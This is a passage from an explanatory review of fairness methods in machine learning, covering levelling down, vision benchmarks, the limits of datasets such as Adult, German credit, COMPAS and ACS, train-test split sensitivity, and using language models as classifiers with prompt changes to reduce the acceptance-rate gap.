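*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that, on tabular data, fairness methods tended to lower the favoured group's acceptance rate and raise the other group's, so they generally did not level down. In 31% to 63% of tasks, depending on the method, the favoured group's acceptance rate fell by a large amount relative to its variation between runs. Earlier studies of images and text had found more levelling down.

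For images, ordinary training compares better with specialised fairness methods than many papers suggest. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets, with five runs for each result. Well-tuned ordinary models could match or beat the fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. The benchmark used different criteria to select the ordinary models and the fairness-trained ones, so small differences between them mean little.

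### How far do the standard datasets support general claims?

Much of the evidence comes from the same few datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German credit and 30 that used COMPAS. A method that works well on all three may suit only these datasets, especially if its inventors adjusted it based on its results on them.

The German credit dataset has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and Cruz and Hardt report that coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex. With a test set of 300 people split evenly between two groups and acceptance rates near 70%, the 95% margin of error for RD is about 0.10, so the data cannot show whether a classifier meets a tolerance of 0.05. Cruz and Hardt also avoided COMPAS because of serious problems in its data collection, including measurement bias and features that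 reveal the label.

Adult is larger, but several of the fair classifiers described earlier were no more accurate on it than rejecting everyone. A paper that reports a small loss of accuracy on Adult should compare its method with that baseline.

The ACS datasets are newer and much larger. The income data that Cruz and Hardt used have 1.6 million rows, so sampling error is negligible for all but very small groups. But all the ACS tasks, whether a study uses five or 120, come from one survey of one country. In these tasks, the model predicts facts such as a person's income, whereas an employer or a bank has to make a decision about the person. So evidence from the ACS is better suited to comparing algorithms than to predicting how much accuracy a particular bank would lose.

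How researchers split a dataset into training and test data can also change the ranking of methods. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison in which Sorelle Friedler and colleagues found that fairness methods were sensitive to this split. It also describes FairGround, a newer collection of datasets that should make wider comparisons easier. Repeating an experiment with different splits shows how much the results vary, but it does not replace data from other sources, because every split contains some of the same people.

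### Language models as classifiers

A company can also ask a large language model whether to accept each applicant and calculate RD by counting the positive answers. If it uses the model through an outside provider, it usually cannot add a constraint to the training, but it can rewrite the prompt or change the worked examples (demonstrations) in it. Nobody can calculate in advance how a new prompt will affect RD, so the company has to try several and measure each, and the prompt with the smallest measured gap may have come out lowest by chance. If the provider also returns the probabilities of the answers, the company can adjust thresholds as it would for any other score.

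*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared conventional fairness methods with language models that used fairer prompts and demonstrations. The conventional methods consistently did better on real tabular data. This is a reason not to replace an ordinary classifier with a language model when applicants' details are already in a table, but it does not show how the two would compare on free text such as application letters.
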